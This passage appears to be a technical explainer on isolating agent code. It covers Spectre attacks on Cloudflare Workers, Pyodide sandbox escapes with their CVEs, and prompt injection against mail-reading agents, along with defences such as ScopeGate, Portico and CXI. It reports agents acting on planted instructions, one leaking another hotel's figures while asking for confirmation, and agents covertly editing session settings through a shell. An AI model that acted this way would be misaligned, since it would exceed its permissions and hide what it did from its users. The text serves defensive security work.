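The attacker and the victim must also share a process. Schwarzl and Pedersen say this was easy to arrange, because any Cloudflare server can run any Worker. Cloudflare's cordons, which separate customers by trust, should still limit which customers an attacker can target.

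The attacker then has to find the secret. Reading all 128 MB that an isolate may use would take nearly three years at 12 bits a second, but the researchers found that V8 arranged memory regularly, which narrows the search. The size of the memory therefore does little to protect one short key.

### Why the detector missed it

Dynamic Process Isolation checked a program only after it had finished running. Its designers expected an attack to need many separate runs, so the detector could act between them. By 2024, a Worker with a long-lived connection could run for more than 20 hours at a time, and the new attack could read the secret within a single run.

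Heavy network traffic also masked the signal, because the code that handles network messages causes many iTLB lookups, which lowers the score. The attack therefore looked like an ordinary Worker that communicates a lot.

The two accounts differ on how serious these weaknesses are. Schwarzl and Pedersen describe a limitation in how Cloudflare had implemented the detector, while the paper calls both problems fundamental because an attacker who controls the network traffic can always dilute the score. The paper is more convincing about the score, since any detector that divides by something the attacker controls will have the same weakness. Cloudflare can fix the late judgement by checking programs while they run.

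### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare says its improved detector accounts for long runs and heavy network use. The company is also investigating whether the detector could recognise traffic that a program is using as a clock.

Cloudflare also made two changes that don't depend on detection. It adopted the V8 sandbox, which removes the raw pointers this attack relied on, and in September 2025 it began using memory protection keys to separate the isolates' heaps. The 2021 study had dismissed the keys as impractical because there are far too few for every isolate to have its own, but Cloudflare lets isolates share them.

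There is less evidence that these repairs work than that the attack does. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that the V8 sandbox stops their version of the attack. In their 2026 paper, they base their case for the keys on how the hardware works. They also warn that some V8 objects still use raw pointers and that other variants of Spectre may succeed.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years. This is only mildly reassuring, because its detector had missed the researchers' attack and Cloudflare doesn't explain what else it searched for. Reading memory this way also leaves the victim's data unchanged, so the victim would be unlikely to notice.

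Cloudflare's documentation before the 2026 paper made a much stronger claim, calling Workers "resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks". It also said that an attack would take at least hours, and that Cloudflare and outside experts had been unable to make one work remotely in production. The page describes the Graz study as still in progress, so this text appears to date from before October 2021.

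The 2026 paper concludes that the software-only measures, restricted clocks and the detector, were insufficient. It describes hardware-backed protection as the most effective option for a shared process. The paper deserves more trust than the older documentation because its authors tested the live service, and two of the five work for the company with the most to lose from the result.

### What a Workers customer can do

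Customers can make it much harder for code written by their own agents to carry out this attack. A Dynamic Worker without network access can't ask an outside server for the time. Someone might still time its replies from outside, or use a binding that reports the time, so the host should supply few bindings and keep them simple. A low CPU limit also helps. At 12 bits a second, a program that stops after 10 milliseconds can read about a tenth of a bit, even with no setup time.

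These settings don't protect customers from other tenants, because each tenant chooses the settings for its own code. Customers can reduce the value of what another tenant might read, for example by using access keys that expire quickly and permit only a few operations.

A binding hides an API key from the guest, but the key may still be in the guest's process, because the host Worker that holds it usually runs on the same thread as the agent code. A Spectre attack could therefore, in principle, read the key even though no function reveals it. The 2026 paper discusses a research system called LeakLess, which keeps secrets in another process or on another machine and inserts them into requests as they leave. Developers have to label each secret by hand, and the paper says it is unclear whether the system could handle Cloudflare's scale. LeakLess also can't protect a secret that the Worker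 needs for its own calculations.

### What WebAssembly runtimes leave to the embedder

The WebAssembly standard doesn't prevent these attacks. WebAssembly's description of its security model says that timing attacks are possible and suggests that runtimes or compilers may add protections. The protection a guest's neighbours get therefore depends on the runtime and on the embedder, the developer who builds the runtime into a product.

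Wasmtime protects several operations where a processor misprediction could be dangerous. It hardens the bounds check when a guest calls a function through a table, and it ensures that a misprediction at a branch with many targets leads to a predictable location.

Wasmtime uses guard pages by default for ordinary 32-bit memories, so there is no bounds check for the processor to mispredict. V8's developers likewise decided that WebAssembly memory needed no extra protection on 64-bit machines. If an embedder configures Wasmtime to use explicit checks, Cranelift adds Spectre protection to each one.

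Wasmtime's documentation calls these measures basic and says that research is continuing. In a discussion on the project's chat server (Martin, Crichton and Ralph, 2024), Crichton explains that Wasmtime's protections against speculative execution are on by default, but that it has none for execution across threads. A guest can't start a thread unless the embedder provides a way to do so, and he suggests that worried embedders not provide one.

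The embedder also decides whether the guest gets a clock. WASI includes clock functions, so a host that supplies all of WASI gives the guest a timing source that Workers deliberately withholds. Most short scripts don't need precise timing, so the host can give them a clock that advances in large steps, or no clock at all. V8's advice is similar, but Cloudflare's experience shows that a coarse clock only slows an attacker down.

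Running scripts in an interpreter probably makes Spectre harder to exploit, as it does with compiler bugs, but relying on this alone would be risky. V8's developers thought an attack through their JavaScript interpreter was plausible enough to add protections there too.

An embedder with valuable secrets or several tenants should therefore run each tenant's code in its own process and keep the application's keys in a separate one. The overhead that ruled this out for Cloudflare is usually manageable for a company that runs only a few dozen agents on its own server.

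## Why did Python sandboxes built on WebAssembly fail in agent products?

These sandboxes failed because Python code inside them could call functions that acted with the host's privileges. Developers had blocked some routes to these functions but missed others. An attacker didn't need a bug in the WebAssembly engine's compiler, and the guest's memory stayed separate from the host's.

### A bridge to JavaScript

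The sandboxes all used Pyodide, a version of CPython (the standard Python interpreter) compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide's developers compile it with Emscripten, a set of tools that also generates JavaScript to supply the host functions. Some of this JavaScript imitates an operating system. For example, when a script opens a file, the JavaScript normally looks for it in an in-memory filesystem.

Other host functions let Python and JavaScript work together, so that a Python script on a web page can change what the page shows. Emscripten also includes functions that take text from the WebAssembly program and run it as JavaScript. A developer can try to hide these functions from scripts, but Python offers many ways to reach them, including `ctypes`, a standard library module that calls compiled C functions directly.

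A browser doesn't let a page's JavaScript open the user's files or start programs. Python code that crosses the bridge into JavaScript there may read the page and act on the website as the logged-in user, but it can't take over the computer. In Node.js, JavaScript can normally do anything the server process can, including reading files, starting programs and contacting other machines.

A Node.js server might keep a database password in an environment variable. A script in Pyodide can't read it directly because the password is outside the guest's linear memory. But if the script can run JavaScript in the host, that JavaScript can look up the password and return it as text, which Emscripten copies into the guest's memory. Every memory access is within bounds, so the engine doesn't stop the program.

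An interpreter whose only imports are WASI functions doesn't have this weakness, because none of those functions runs JavaScript.

### Seven products

*Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) describes escapes from seven products that use Pyodide. Tokarev and Pearl work for Cyera, a data-security company, and presented the results in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

Cyera found the escapes in n8n and Grist first. The researchers then searched GitHub and the npm registry for other software that loads Pyodide. In each product they tested, they checked whether a script could use `ctypes` to call Emscripten's functions, and worked out which files, secrets and services the host process could reach. `ctypes` was available in all seven:

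| Product | Purpose | JavaScript host | Project's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Automating work across online services | Node.js | Replaced Pyodide with a separate Python runner |
| Grist | Spreadsheets with Python formulas | Node.js | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium | Running code written by users or models | Node.js | Archived the project without fixing this flaw |
| smolagents | Building AI agents | Deno | Removed the optional Pyodide feature |
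| langchain-sandbox | Running code for LangChain-style agents | Deno | Archived the project |
| stlite | Turning Python scripts into web and desktop apps | Electron, or Node.js if the developer chooses it | No code change |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | Node.js | No code change |

All seven sandboxes failed, but this doesn't show that every Pyodide sandbox would, because the researchers started with two products they had already broken and then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. Their checklist would have excluded any product that had removed `ctypes`, and they don't say how many products they excluded. They also found other software with similar restrictions but didn't test it.

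Not all seven products were meant to confine hostile code. cibuildwheel uses Pyodide to test packages built for it. The same tests run as ordinary programs when a developer builds for Windows or macOS, so probably no one relied on Pyodide to contain them. Still, a test hidden in a dependency could steal the tokens that a build server uses to publish packages. The project told Cyera that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolation, which seems fair in this case.

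stlite's developers gave the same answer. Its desktop apps run in Electron, a framework for building such apps from web pages, and by default Pyodide runs in Electron's sandboxed browser window. A developer who wants the app to open folders on the user's disk can move Pyodide into Node.js with one setting. Python code that crosses the bridge then has all the rights of the desktop app.

Cyera benefits commercially from alarming findings, so outside confirmation matters. Public advisories confirm the flaws in n8n and Grist, and both projects changed their designs. Outside support is weaker for the other products. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026), a trade-press report on the talk, repeats Cyera's findings without testing them.

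### n8n: blocking one route to a shell

n8n connects services such as Salesforce, Slack and company databases, and organisations also use it to carry out actions that AI agents choose. Its Code node lets users add their own Python or JavaScript to a workflow.

n8n had replaced Python's usual function for running shell commands with one that raises an error. It had also blocked the module that connects Python to JavaScript. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, report two ways around these restrictions. Python's usual function only passes the command to a lower-level C function, and scripts could still call that one. n8n had also made its changes in only one part of the Python environment, and an internal Pyodide function could run code where they didn't apply.

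The CVE Program's public catalogue of security flaws lists this one as CVE-2025-68668, with a severity of 9.9 (*n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, 2025). It affected every n8n version from 1.0.0 until 2.0.0. An attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows, which many employees may have.

A regular n8n user can see only their own workflows and credentials. Commands that run with n8n's rights can change its database, so a user who can run them could make themselves an administrator and get every credential the organisation stored there. Running n8n in a container would not prevent this, because the container has access to the database.

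### Grist: a sandbox with no barrier

Grist is a spreadsheet program that uses Python for its formulas. The CVE Program's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24002, a Grist vulnerability with a severity of 9.1. A malicious spreadsheet could start programs on the server as soon as someone opened it. According to the entry, "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier".

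Grist also relied on a blocklist, a list of things that code may not use. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) describes three ways past it. Two used `ctypes`, and one used Python's ability to examine how its classes are related. Code can reach other objects from most Python objects, and some of these still held references to the functions Grist had hidden.

The flaw affected only servers whose administrators had chosen Pyodide as the sandbox. Tokarev warns that an attack on Grist's hosted service could expose many customers, but notes that this service uses gVisor instead of Pyodide. The main risk was therefore to organisations running Grist themselves. When the CVE Program published the n8n and Grist entries, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

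### Terrarium: an object that leads back to the host

The AI company Cohere released Terrarium as open-source software for running Python code written by users or language models. Its developers restricted the bridge by giving the guest a small set of substitute JavaScript objects, including a fake `document`, the object that represents the web page in a browser.

CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) traces the host's exposure to the fake `document`, an ordinary JavaScript object that inherited from a built-in object belonging to the host. Guest code could follow this inheritance chain to the host's own functions and run commands as root, the most powerful account, inside Terrarium's container. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 9.3.

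A guest that receives an object directly can also reach everything accessible from that object. The developers could have checked every function on the fake `document` and still missed this problem. Cloudflare's stubs avoid it because they only forward calls.

The container limited the damage, but code running as root could read the container's environment variables and contact databases and internal services on its network. The CERT Coordination Center says an attacker might also be able to escape the container.

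Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI tools. Cohere fixed it in Terrarium 1.0.1, then archived the project. Cyera had separately reported that scripts could use `ctypes`. Version 1.0.1 doesn't fix this second flaw, CVE-2026-61522, which also has a severity of 9.3. According to the CERT Coordination Center's note, Terrarium's users will be told to upgrade or move to other software, but only moving protects them from both flaws.

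### Blocking a function or removing it

A blocklist works only if its author knows every route to a dangerous function. Python makes this difficult because programs can inspect the interpreter's objects while they run, and the available objects change with each version of Python and each library the application loads.

Tokarev and Pearl recommend listing the modules scripts may use and blocking all others, including `ctypes`. This closes many routes at once, but a script might still reach a blocked module through an object it is allowed to use.

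Developers can also build a version of Pyodide without the Emscripten functions that run JavaScript or start programs, so scripts can't call those functions. But Pyodide still needs other host functions to exchange values with JavaScript, so developers would have to examine those too and repeat the work for each new version.

Tokarev and Itach argue that the lasting fix is to run the code without permission to start programs or read secrets. A script that reaches the host then has little it can use. The fixes to Grist and n8n both follow this approach but remove different permissions.

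### What Deno's permissions change

Grist 1.7.9, released in January 2026, runs Pyodide in Deno instead of Node.js. A Deno process needs explicit permission to open files, use the network, read environment variables or start programs. Python code may still cross the bridge into JavaScript, but it then has only the permissions of that process. According to Tokarev, the attacks he demonstrated no longer give reliable control of the server under the standard settings.

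The fix is weaker if the product needs many permissions. Tokarev and Pearl report that Grist lets its Deno process read environment variables, so administrators should keep passwords out of that process's environment. Using Grist's setting to skip Deno brings back the original risk.

smolagents, an agent-building library from the AI company Hugging Face, already ran Pyodide in Deno when Cyera tested it. It gave Deno permission to start programs so that agents could use tools. A program that Deno starts is an ordinary process, which Deno's permissions don't restrict, so this one permission undermined the others. The flaw, CVE-2026-10613, has a severity of 8.3. It affected only developers who had chosen the Pyodide option, which Hugging Face removed in May 2026.

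The evidence from langchain-sandbox is harder to interpret. Tokarev and Pearl say that a script could call a C function for running commands, and that Deno's permission to start programs didn't apply because Emscripten emulated the call. It isn't clear from their description whether a real program started. A call that stayed within Emscripten's emulated operating system may have done little harm, but starting a real program without permission would be a serious failure of Deno's controls. The case shows that developers should test their permission settings with Pyodide running, but it isn't enough to rule out Deno as a fix.

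Deno checks permissions in the same process that runs the guest, so a guest that exploited a V8 bug to run its own machine code could bypass those checks. Grist's developers have long recommended gVisor for production servers and keep Pyodide for places where gVisor can't run.

### What moving the code did for n8n

n8n stopped using Pyodide by default. The Hacker News' *New n8n Vulnerability (9.9 CVSS) Lets Authenticated Users Execute System Commands* (2026) reports that n8n introduced a separate program for running Python, called a task runner, as an option in version 1.111.0. It became the default in version 2.0.0.

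The runner uses an ordinary Python interpreter, so it has no bridge to n8n's JavaScript and no WebAssembly boundary. A script that gets past the runner's checks can make system calls, and the operating system has to contain it.

How well this works depends on the runner's mode. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner under its own user account. The two processes have separate memory, but the runner can open the same files as n8n, so an escaped script has the same access to stored credentials. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this arrangement "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner is in a separate container from n8n's process and files.

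n8n uses internal mode unless the administrator changes the setting, although it has deprecated that mode from version 3.0. Tokarev and Pearl, however, describe the fix as a move to external runners. *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but n8n instructs administrators to add a second container and set the mode themselves. Someone who installs only the main image may therefore have less protection than they think.

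The checks inside the runner kept failing. At least six more flaws in the Python node became public in the first half of 2026:

| Published | Flaw | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | CVE-2026-0863 | Takeover of n8n in internal mode; code execution in the runner's container in external mode |
| 4 February | CVE-2026-25115 | Code execution outside the sandbox, with a more limited effect in external mode |
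| 25 February | CVE-2026-27494 | Takeover of the n8n host in internal mode; possible access to other tasks in external mode |
| 4 May | CVE-2026-42234 | Code execution in the runner's container |
| 23 June | CVE-2026-49444 | Code execution in the runner's container |
| 30 June | CVE-2026-56777 | Access to the runner's internal Python objects and, under some settings, its environment variables |

The February entries come from GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, and the May entry comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026). INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, published the June entries, *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) and *CVE-2026-56777* (2026).

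The January flaw resembled the earlier ones, even though n8n's rules had become much stricter. The runner examined each script before running it and rejected imports and many built-in functions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* explains that researchers at the software company JFrog combined text formatting with error handling to recover objects that the rules were meant to block. The method depended partly on a change in Python 3.10, so a new language version can open a gap in existing rules.

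In external mode, such a mistake gives an attacker the runner's container instead of the whole n8n server. The severity scores reflect this difference. On the older version of the scale, the original Pyodide flaw scored 9.9, and INCIBE rates CVE-2026-49444 at 8.5. INCIBE also rates CVE-2026-49444 at 7.1 on the newer version, but comparing that score with 9.9 would exaggerate the improvement.

Putting a runner in a separate container doesn't protect its users from each other. In n8n's example configuration, a runner shuts down only after 15 seconds without work, so one user's task may run in the same process as an earlier user's. A script that escaped the runner's checks might then read or change the other user's data. Giving each user a separate runner would reduce this risk.

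Moving Python also didn't protect the short JavaScript expressions that users write in workflows, which n8n still evaluated in its main process. The Hacker News' *Two High-Severity n8n Flaws Allow Authenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes another flaw that JFrog found in January, CVE-2026-1470, in these expressions. An attacker who escaped the sandbox gained n8n's own rights. The flaw scored 9.9 for severity, the same as the Pyodide flaw.

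n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends further limits on the runner. Administrators can run it under an account with few rights, make most of its filesystem read-only, and use AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to stop it from reading the environment variables of running processes. These are sensible precautions, but the same page calls the external container "a fully isolated environment". That is too strong, because an ordinary container shares the machine's kernel and the runner can share data between tasks.

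### List what the host can do

A developer who embeds an interpreter with an open bridge should list everything the host process can do and assume the guest can do the same. The list should include the files the process can open, the programs it can start, the network addresses it can reach, the secrets in its memory and environment variables, and the permissions those secrets grant in other services.

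Suppose an application uses Pyodide in Node.js to draw charts from spreadsheets that users upload. Each script needs only one spreadsheet and a way to return an image. If the server process also holds a database password and can reach the company's internal network, a script that escapes the sandbox gets the password and access to the network.

The developer can instead run Pyodide in a new container for each user, under an account with few rights. The container holds the spreadsheet but no passwords, and the kernel blocks its network access. A script that crosses the bridge can then only read the spreadsheet it already had and use processor time up to the container's limit. To do more, it would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel or in the program that receives the image.

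The developer can check the list by running a short JavaScript test directly in the host process, without Pyodide. If the test can open a customer's file or contact the database, the developer should assume agent code can too.

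## What can go wrong when the sandbox works as designed?

An agent can do serious harm using only the functions the developer chose to give it, because a sandbox limits what agent code can reach but doesn't control how the code uses what it can reach.

### Mail in the chat room

Suppose a support team wants an agent to post a summary of each day's email in its chat room. The host supplies one binding that reads the mailbox and another that posts to the room, and it cuts off the network. Summarising takes a language model, so the agent starts with a program that returns the messages to the model:

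```js
return await env.MAIL.listToday();
```

The model reads the messages and writes another program to post the summary. An attacker wrote one of the messages, and in it tells the model to post all the others in full. If the model complies, its program copies the day's mail into the room, where outside contractors can read it.

Both programs stay in their isolates and call permitted functions with valid arguments. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of attack as one in which the agent is authorized but the use is unintended.

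Models differ widely in how often they comply with planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%. The study counted attempts in a test environment rather than successful attacks, but a developer still can't treat a model's refusal as a security boundary.

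### Separating reading from posting

The host can give one program access to the mailbox and another access to the chat room. *LACUNA* (2026), a design in which a compiler checks agent code before it runs, relies on this separation. Code without a network capability cannot send what it has read, despite any hidden instruction to do so.

In the example, separate programs aren't enough, because the same model carries text from one to the other. The work has to be split between two models as well. One could read the mail and return only values in a fixed form, such as a category for each message, while another that never sees the mail writes the post. This keeps an attacker's instructions out of the second model, but it also keeps out what customers wrote, so the team gets "14 messages, 3 urgent" instead of a paragraph about what customers want.

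### Restricting recipients

A host function can refuse any destination that isn't on a list. Many agent frameworks leave this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic examined public versions of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account.

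Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the operator writes and no model can change. It refuses unknown tools, unapproved recipients and payments above a ceiling. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the test, but that sample is small. A checker that wrongly refused a fifth of legitimate calls would still allow all 10 about 11% of the time.

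An early version of ScopeGate had a mistake like the ones in the chat-history wrapper. The value NaN ("not a number") passed the check on the payment ceiling. The repaired version accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range.

A recipient list stops the agent from sending mail to an attacker's address, but it doesn't stop the attack in the example, because the team's room is on the list. A stricter rule would let the agent post only to rooms where every member is allowed to read the mailbox. The contractors would then have to leave the room, or the agent would have to post elsewhere.

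### Asking a person

The host can show each post to a team member and send it only after that person approves. A careful reader would notice if the post contained a page of customers' letters instead of a summary. The person has to see the exact text and destination, because the model's description of the post may be wrong.

When a call needs the user's confirmation, the host function must hold it until the user answers, because a model can ask for confirmation and then proceed without it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asked its user to confirm they had clearance to see another hotel's figures, and included the figures in the same reply.

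Reviewing fifty posts a day for approval, at 20 seconds each, takes about 17 minutes, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless posts may stop reading them. Approval therefore works better for rare and serious actions, such as payments, than for routine messages.

### Tracking where data came from

The host could also block posts that contain text from the mailbox, but this is hard to enforce because a JavaScript string carries no record of its source and a program can rearrange or encode the text before posting it. A cautious host can treat everything a program outputs as mail once the program has read any. In the example, the same rule would have to cover everything the model writes after reading the mail, so it would block the summary along with the leak.

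More precise tracking needs a programming language that supports it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compiles agent code written in a restricted form of Scala, whose compiler tracks the capabilities the code uses. The restricted language forbids features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could let a capability go untracked. It still allows exceptions, which the paper acknowledges could leak information. A platform that runs ordinary JavaScript can't offer these checks.

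An agent also can't determine whether to act on a text just by knowing its source. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examines a defence that accepts only records with a valid signature. If a trusted program collects an attacker's document and signs it, the signature is valid, so the defence accepts the record and the hostile instructions in it. Similarly, the attacker's email in the example did come from the mail server.

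### The confused deputy

A host function runs with the host's rights, but the guest chooses the arguments. If the guest can use them to make the function do something the guest has no right to do, security researchers call the function a confused deputy.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave the problem its name, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts that a user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler's permissions allowed this even though the user wasn't allowed to change the file.

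A developer could repeat this mistake by giving the mailbox agent a function `saveAttachment(id, path)`. The host would write the attachment wherever the guest specified, perhaps over the host's own configuration. The usual fix is to replace the path with a capability, such as a WASI directory handle that the guest already holds. The guest then can't make the host write anywhere the guest couldn't write directly.

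A tool can check an account's permissions correctly and still return data outside the agent's current task. Baig and colleagues tested agents on a hotel-management service. The agent's account had rights to three hotels, but the task concerned only one. The service's tool took a hotel number and correctly checked that the account could see that hotel. When a user gave a plausible business reason for comparing hotels, the agent requested another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it all 26 times.

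Calling these 26 cases leaks is debatable, because a user with rights to all three hotels might reasonably want such a comparison. The trials with planted instructions are clearer evidence of an attack, and 46 of the 132 returned data from another hotel. In both sets, the check tested only whether the account was allowed to see the data, regardless of the current task.

Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel number from the tool, so the server chose the hotel from the agent's session. In 56 trials with the business request, no agent got another hotel's data through the tool's own interface. But 12 agents used a shell to change the session settings, which the test system kept in an ordinary file, and none told the user. The deployed service keeps these settings in a signed token that an agent can't forge.

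This result carries over well to isolates, where the guest has no shell and, on Cloudflare, the host can keep the hotel number in a stub's props. A developer would reintroduce the weakness by storing the number in a database or virtual file that the guest can write to.

The deputy can also be another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is only allowed to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the order. Removing the inbox agent's payment function doesn't help if it can still ask the finance agent to pay. The host has to pass the read-only limit along with the request and enforce it before the payment.

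### Ways out with the network off

A guest with no network access can still send information out through the host functions it calls and the output it returns to the host. Even a binding that only searches an outside service sends the search text to that service.

The sandboxed program's return value usually goes into the model's context. Any private data in that value can then reappear in the agent's answer, in the next program or in a call to another tool. If the application displays the answer as a web page, an image link in the answer can make the user's browser contact an outside server. The application can prevent this by showing plain text or removing outside images.

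The host can limit return values to numbers and fixed categories, but a hostile program can still encode data in them. A choice among eight categories carries three bits, so a program that labels 100 messages can return 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text. Such limits prevent the program from copying mail in bulk, but it can still steal a short password.

Stored state can carry data and instructions from one run to another. Suppose one run reads the attacker's email and saves a note saying that customers want their letters posted in full. The next day, a run with access to the chat room reads the note, which now looks like the agent's own record. The host can give each task a separate store, or record where each note came from and treat notes based on email as untrusted. Separate stores prevent the agent from learning across tasks, and recording sources takes extra work in every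 function that reads or writes the store.

Logs can often be read by more people than the original data can. A program that prints an email while handling an error may expose it to every developer with access to the logging service. Another agent may later read the log to diagnose the error and follow instructions in the email. The host can shorten guest output, keep it out of shared logs and delete it after a few days, although these measures make failures harder to investigate.

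Output that goes straight to a terminal can also contain the special character sequences that Wasmtime filters out. Its documentation warns that on some terminals these sequences can be used to read the output of previous commands or mislead the user about what is on the screen. The filter doesn't remove private text.

### Rights that outlast their purpose

A task may need a right for only one step, but the right may remain available afterward. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls such a right lingering authority and presents Portico, a system that takes it away.

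In the paper's main example, a coding agent must add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it finds that a second file also needs changing, it requests access. Portico checks the request against rules written before the task began and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that step. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, Portico blocks the attempt before it affects the file.

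Portico acts only on events from trusted software or people, such as the result of a test that Portico itself started. The agent can't extend a right by saying it needs more time, and Portico also ignores the agent's claim to have finished a step.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never cancelled them:

| Test | Portico | Without cancellation |
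|---|---|---|
| Late attempts to read a file that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late attempts to write a file that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results confirm that cancellation works as intended. They don't show how often agents misuse old rights, because the late attempts were built into the tests.

A broader test used 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden files and actions. Forbidden actions took place in 86% of runs with an ordinary sandbox that restricted the agent's files, network access and processes, and in none with Portico. Portico and the scorer used the same written rules to decide what was forbidden, so the result shows that Portico enforced those rules but not that the rules were right.

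Portico also made the agent less useful. On coding tasks, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 with the ordinary sandbox. When Portico granted only the initial rights and refused all later requests, the success rate fell to 21%. On 14 tasks in real software projects, every configuration, including the one with full access, succeeded without a violation, so those tests show no security benefit. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write the rules.

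The experiments used file, shell, git and network tools, not isolates or WebAssembly. The idea carries over easily, because a host function can check whether a right still applies each time the guest calls it:

```js
let open = true;
const mail = {
  async read(id) {
    if (!open) throw new Error("Access has ended");
    return mailbox.read(id);
  },
};
```

The host keeps the variable `open` and sets it to `false` to cancel access when the step ends. An isolate that runs one snippet and then shuts down loses its rights anyway, unless the host gives the same bindings to the next snippet. Cancellation matters more for interpreters that keep running between snippets and for programs that have subscribed to new messages. It can't take back mail that the program or the model has already read.

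### Tying an action to its justification

Portico controls when an agent may use a right. CXI, the system presented in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), focuses on what justified a particular action. It lets an agent read untrusted text but limits which parts of an action that text may determine.

Suppose an automated test fails and its log contains the name of the broken file. Under CXI, an agent may use the log to decide which file to repair, after trusted code has checked that the name is a valid path inside the project. The log cannot be used to approve the repair, even if it contains the word "approved". The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but if another agent reads that comment, CXI treats the text as untrusted again.

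Before an action runs, CXI requires three kinds of permission:

- Each important value, such as a recipient or file path, must come from a trusted source or pass a check made for that particular value.
- The actual effect, such as the exact change to a set of files, must match what a trusted checker approved.
- The action must have a permission to happen now, which CXI uses up so that untrusted text can't trigger it repeatedly.

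All three must refer to the same action, so an agent can't get approval for one change and then make another.

Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions in 400 test episodes on code repositories. Agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change wasn't authorised, and in 35 the change ran but didn't complete the task. Episodes in the first two of these three groups couldn't have produced an unauthorised action, so the finding rests on the other 266. A further 720 episodes used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Agents completed 199 of these safely, but that total combines six defence settings, so it isn't a success rate for CXI alone.

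Other tests show why checking actions before they run is useful. When Santos-Grueiro asked models to choose between an authorised action and one based on untrusted text, they chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. In a set of 192 cases, checking only an action's format let unauthorised actions run every time, while CXI blocked them and allowed the legitimate ones.

The main drawback is the work of writing the policy. The paper's policy covers 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and the author wrote 141 tests for its checks. A review of the first version found 18 problems, half of them serious, such as overly broad permissions. A developer without the author's expertise would probably make more mistakes.

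Santos-Grueiro didn't test CXI in isolates or WebAssembly either, but one of its requirements is easier to meet there. CXI protects only actions that pass through its check, and an isolate without network access can act only through host functions.

CXI checks actions one at a time and tracks what influenced each value, but this tracking is harder when a model writes programs. If the model writes a program after reading a hostile email, the email may have influenced every line, including how often a loop runs. The host should therefore choose the recipient before the program starts, and could supply a `post` function that works only once.

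### Do narrow interfaces already solve this?

Some developers argue that good tools make most sandboxing unnecessary. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, distinguishes personal assistants with broad access to a user's computer from shared agents built for one task. It argues that the word "sandbox" means little for shared agents because their tools are ordinary web services, which companies already know how to secure.

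This holds for a large class of failures. The hotel experiment shows how much a developer gains by removing one parameter, and a narrow interface is much easier to write than a policy for a system like CXI.

But existing security policies mostly control which actions an account may perform, and in the mailbox example the account is allowed to do both things the attacker needs. Octopus Deploy itself says agents must be able to act to be useful. An attacker can plant instructions to try to trigger any action the developer permits, and the most useful agents have both access to private data and a way to communicate.

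For the mailbox agent, the host can choose the chat room, allow one post a day and limit it to 500 characters. An attacker could then no longer make the agent copy the day's mail into the chat. But 500 characters can still hold a customer's name, address and bank account number, so someone should read the post before it goes to a room with outside contractors.
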